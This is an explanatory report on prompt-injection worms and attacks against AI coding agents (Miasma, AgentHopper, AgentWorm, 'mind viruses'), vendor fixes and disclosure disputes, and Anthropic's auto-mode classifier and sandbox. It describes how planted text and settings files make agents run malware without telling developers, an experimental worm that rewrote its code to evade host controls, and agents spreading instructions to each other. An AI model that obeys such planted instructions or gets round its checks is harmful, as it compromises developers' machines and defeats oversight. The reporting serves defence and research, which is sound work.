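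Worms that spread through coding agents' settings files appeared in 2026. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) analyses Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and spreads through public collections of software packages, and its variant Miasma. Both search a developer's computer for the settings files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other agents, and add a command that runs at the start of every session. The program around the model runs this command, so the model cannot refuse it. Some agents, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, read standing instructions from a text file, to which the worm adds an instruction to run the malware without telling the developer.

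In these worms, such as Miasma, the malicious settings are already in the repository. Rehberger's AgentHopper instead uses planted text to change the settings, and an agent has to fall for that text at every step. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Miasma started as soon as a developer opened an infected project in an AI coding tool. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* found that Miasma used seven such settings files, some of them for ordinary package managers that don't involve AI.

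The worms spread using stolen GitHub tokens, which give programs access to a developer's account. A passphrase on a key does not protect a token, so Tenable advises developers to replace their tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package. Branch protection could block some of the worms' uploads.

In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories because of the Miasma worm, according to *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026). That number is not a count of infected repositories, because OpenSourceMalware found that the shutdown covered repositories by owner and was not limited to one compromised team. Microsoft said it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content" and restored some of them after review, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos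 after hackers compromised them*.

Other attacks exploited the same weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a worm that added malicious MCP servers to AI assistants' settings, much as Rehberger had done with Amp and Kiro. In August 2026, a new version of Shai-Hulud compromised more than 440 packages. Five days later, OX Security still found five GitHub repositories distributing infected settings files for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code (*Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief*, 2026).

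AgentHopper is an ordinary program that spreads by exploiting AI agents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that uses an AI agent to carry out its attacks. It runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the graphics processors of computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut it off. The worm examines each target, works out an attack and tries another if the first one fails, rather than working from a fixed list of flaws. AgentHopper stopped working once vendors had patched the four known flaws it exploited.

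Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8 percent of the network. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. The conditions favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none had active defence software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that patching, isolating machines and revoking stolen credentials would still block the worm's paths.

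The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past security controls on its host machine, so the researchers had placed the controls containing it outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them. Copilot, Amp and Kiro did not separate the agent from the settings meant to restrain it.

Agents can also spread harmful instructions by messaging each other. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an experimental worm that gets an agent to write malicious instructions into its most trusted configuration file. The agent carries them out at the start of its next session and passes them on to other agents, for example in a shared chat.

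*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would pass on ideas and instructions because another agent had persuaded them to. In one experiment, agents exchanged messages in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Each agent could edit a file that became part of its standing instructions. Agents with the "virus" in that file infected the next agent in 55 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for agents that had saved it elsewhere. Letting agents rewrite their own instructions helped the virus survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

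Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all spread, even when the researchers developed new versions of the viruses to get past it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the virus. The researchers also looked at real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start such a virus but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

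The warning would probably be less effective against AgentHopper. A mind virus has to persuade each agent to pass it on, whereas AgentHopper's text only has to get an agent to run a program, which then copies the virus. Another experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. On a simulated social network, their viruses failed to spread through posts alone, partly because the agents weakened the message when they reposted it. The researchers had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, only after they added an install script that overwrote the agent's instructions file.

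## What the vendors fixed, and how the talk says to secure agents

By the time Rehberger spoke in Hamburg, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had fixed the flaws he demonstrated in their coding agents. Cognition had stopped answering him, and Google had listed some of Antigravity's flaws as known issues.

| Product | Reported | Fixed | CVE or advisory | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | CVE-2025-55284 | Anthropic tightened the allowlist |
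| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft closed the route into YOLO mode |
| Amazon Q Developer | 4 July 2025 (`find`) | 17 July 2025 (`find`), 29 July 2025 (DNS leak) | AWS-2025-019; no CVE for `find` | `find`, `ping` and `dig` need approval |
| AWS Kiro | After its release in July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | AWS-2025-019 | Changes to settings files need approval in Supervised mode |
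| Devin | 6 April 2025 | – | – | Cognition acknowledged the report, then went silent |
| Antigravity | November 2025 | – | Google's list of known issues | Google said it was working on fixes |

Anthropic took 11 days to release a fix, Amazon took 13 for the `find` flaw, and Microsoft took 44. The dates behind these figures come from Embrace The Red and AWS's bulletin of 7 October 2025. Claude Code updates itself, so most of its users had the fix before the flaw became public. According to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Anthropic later forced users of old versions to update.

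Amazon fixed its flaws quickly but did not publish its customer bulletin until 82 days after the `find` fix. Users had to restart or upgrade the extension to get the new version, so some may have kept using a vulnerable one without knowing it. AWS promises Kiro's approval prompt only in Supervised mode, which leaves out developers who use the more independent Autopilot mode. AWS also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as both the affected version and the release with the fix.

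Cognition acknowledged the Devin report within a few days. According to Embrace The Red, it then left Rehberger's questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days, after which he published. His posts on Devin mention no fix. At the time, Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability*, dated January 2025, asked researchers to email their findings. By May 2026, Cognition had moved to HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and promised in *Security* to acknowledge reports within 48 hours. It set no deadline for a fix, promising only to work "as quickly as possible", and asked researchers not to publish before the fix.

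According to Embrace The Red, Google began to document the flaws Antigravity had inherited from Windsurf only after researchers reported them again in the week of the launch. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard. He thought the flaws were fairly simple to fix and advised developers to consider other editors in the meantime. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, the security company Pillar Security reported a later flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward.

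### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Amazon fixed the `find` flaw but would not give it a CVE. Many companies rely on the CVE catalogue to learn which software needs an urgent update. Amazon first asked Rehberger to delay publication so that it could assign a CVE, and he waited about four weeks. The day before his post appeared, AWS decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and therefore did not qualify. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that he does not understand what AWS meant and finds it alarming if customers never hear of such flaws.

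AWS may have meant that the malicious file must already be on the developer's computer, which is also true when a malicious document exploits a flaw in a PDF reader. Vendors routinely assign CVEs to such flaws. Microsoft assigned one to the Copilot flaw, which had the same impact and required no more of the user. The Hacker News (2026) lists later CVEs for Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, all for cases where a project's settings or an attacker's text caused a program to run. Amazon itself assigned two in June 2026, for the configuration flaws in Amazon Q that the security company Wiz had reported in April. Those attacks required developers to open and trust a malicious project, which is at least as much as the `find` attack required.

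Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on Claude Computer Use because its disclaimer already covered the risk. That decision is easier to defend because the product was a beta and the warning was public, but a disclaimer only moves the risk to the user. In the abstract of his 2026 paper, Rehberger criticises the industry for building insecure systems while shifting responsibility to end users.

Several of these replies rest on the argument that users should not open untrusted material. An agent that sees only trusted files is safer, and developers have long known not to run a stranger's program. But reading a file is different from running it. Developers read source code to decide whether to trust it, and doing so in an ordinary text editor is harmless. With a vulnerable agent, asking what the code does can be enough to start the attack. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that unusual instructions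 in a project's README, its introductory file, might influence what Claude Code does.

Users also cannot always tell what they are opening. Tag characters are invisible, and a planted ticket can reach the agent through a service that the whole team uses. AWS states in its bulletin on the Amazon Q leak that the attack requires a developer to "accept a prompt-injected suggestion", but also that the commands ran without confirmation, so the developer was never asked to approve them. The problem persisted after the 2025 fixes. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes an attack that needed only a crafted project and a message from the user to the agent. Users who are careful with unknown projects expose their agents to fewer attacks, but vendors cannot rely on that care to stop an attack.

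### Why an approval step outlasts a refusal

After the talk, an audience member asked how good the fixes were. According to heise online, Rehberger answered that slightly different wording would not get around them. That is because of where the fixes are.

Rehberger concluded from the code changes that Amazon had moved the `find` command in Amazon Q from the "readonly" category to "mutate". When the model requests `find`, the program around it now checks the category and asks the developer for approval. The check doesn't depend on the planted text that led to the request, so any attack that uses `find` brings up the same prompt, however the attacker words that text.

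By contrast, Rehberger calls a model's refusals "suggestions, and not a security boundary", because they depend on the text the model reads, including the attacker's part, and changing that text can change the answer. The model in Amazon Q refused his attempts to download malware until he found a version it accepted. An attacker can also keep testing privately and use only the version that works.

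Rehberger had suggested asking the user only when `find` came with options that start another program or delete files. Amazon's fix produces more prompts, but it does not depend on someone having thought of every dangerous option.

Such a check protects only against actions that pass through it. Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, runs commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment), limits network access and stops the agent from writing outside the project folder. These rules are in code, so an attacker can't defeat them by rewording a prompt. But Pillar Security found that one of Antigravity's file-search tools counted as a built-in tool and ran before Secure Mode could examine the request. By combining a prompt injection with this tool, an attacker could run any program on a developer's computer, even in Secure Mode.

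### Assume breach

Rehberger's general advice is to "assume breach", an established security principle in which defenders plan as though an attacker has already got in and work out what the attacker could reach. For an AI agent, this means assuming that an attacker could have chosen the model's next action. Heise online quotes him as saying, "The model is not a trustworthy actor in your threat model." All security controls therefore belong after the model's output, where ordinary code can check an action or limit its effects.

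He had five recommendations for companies:

- Disable YOLO mode and similar settings for the whole company.
- Run agents in containers or other sandboxes.
- Prefer cloud-based coding agents, because they are better isolated.
- Keep secrets that open other systems off developers' machines.
- Review the security of the agents in use regularly.

Running an agent in the cloud keeps an attacker off the developer's laptop, but the agent can still leak secrets. Rehberger's work on Devin showed that it leaked the secrets its users had stored with it, even though it ran in the cloud. He advised users to assume an attacker could obtain any secret on Devin's machine, and to keep Devin away from sensitive data and important infrastructure. How much the cloud helps therefore depends on what the company gives the agent and whether the vendor restricts the agent's network connections.

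He advises Antigravity users to turn off automatic execution, approve commands by hand and allowlist only commands they would trust the agent to run. Because people cannot see tag characters, he suggests that companies scan code for them in their automated pipelines. For MCP tools, he considers a compromise in which read-only tools run freely and the developer approves those that can destroy data or contact outside systems. But he adds that read-only tools can leak data too, as `ping` did in Amazon Q.

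Security guidance from September 2026, which people at AWS helped to write, takes the same position. "The model is never the control," write Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as quoted by Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. For company data, they say the system should filter records by the user's permissions before the model receives any, because someone can persuade the agent to ignore an instruction to show only permitted records. Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend that no single agent have all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. This is hard to apply to coding agents, which often need all three to do their job.

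### The normalization of deviance

Vendors keep shipping agents that ignore this widely shared advice. Rehberger attributes this to the "normalization of deviance", sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad follows, and breaking the rule becomes normal practice. The standard example is the Challenger disaster of 1986. NASA had kept launching space shuttles although the seals on their booster rockets showed damage, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed and all seven people on board died.

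Rehberger set out the parallel in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length. Models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has influenced what they read, yet companies let them take actions that can have serious consequences. Because this usually goes well, vendors and their customers become less careful or drop human oversight, and come to "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". In Hamburg he pointed out that people now accept agents that can run arbitrary commands on a developer's machine, which they would never have accepted from a conventional program.

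Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) fit this account. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything, such as any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

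The argument is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it gives no way to predict when a disaster will come or how large it will be. It also holds only if the rule people are abandoning was a good one. A vendor could reply that it dropped a rule because the rule did not work, and Anthropic made roughly that case for approval prompts.

### Automated approval in 2026

Many of the 2025 fixes simply added another approval prompt for the developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, and by August the rate was 97 percent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate is not in itself a mistake. The study of 1,053 paid testers is more worrying because they refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

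Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier model that checks each action the agent requests and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

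In the study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), while the testers refused 143. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have added almost no protection, and 110 would still have got through. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, but that would not easily explain so wide a gap.

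People do better when asked to approve a whole plan. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Human approval may still be useful if the program asks for it rarely and about something worth reading.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex agent, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded.

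The result is impressive, but it is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. With permission checks off and no extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. The true success rate could also be above zero. If all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. But ten repetitions of one scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs' attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would optimise against their target model.

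In a separate test of auto mode, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points, so the miss rate in normal use should be lower. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

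Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wants more independent confirmation and notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study still got through. Later in August, Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run his code in up to 80 percent of attempts. By Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports both the attack and the reply. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, so it does not contradict the Trajectory Labs result.

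Auto mode follows Rehberger's advice in one respect, since it checks requests after the model has made them. But the check is also done by a model, which can make mistakes, so he still wants a sandbox around it. After the August test, he again told developers to isolate unattended agents, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

Anthropic has also been moving toward isolation with an optional sandbox for Claude Code, which lets the agent write in the project folder and blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, so isolation can also help developers who are tired of approving them. In a May 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a user or the model's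 own creativity. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability the agent needs, and Anthropic gave this work as a reason for building auto mode.
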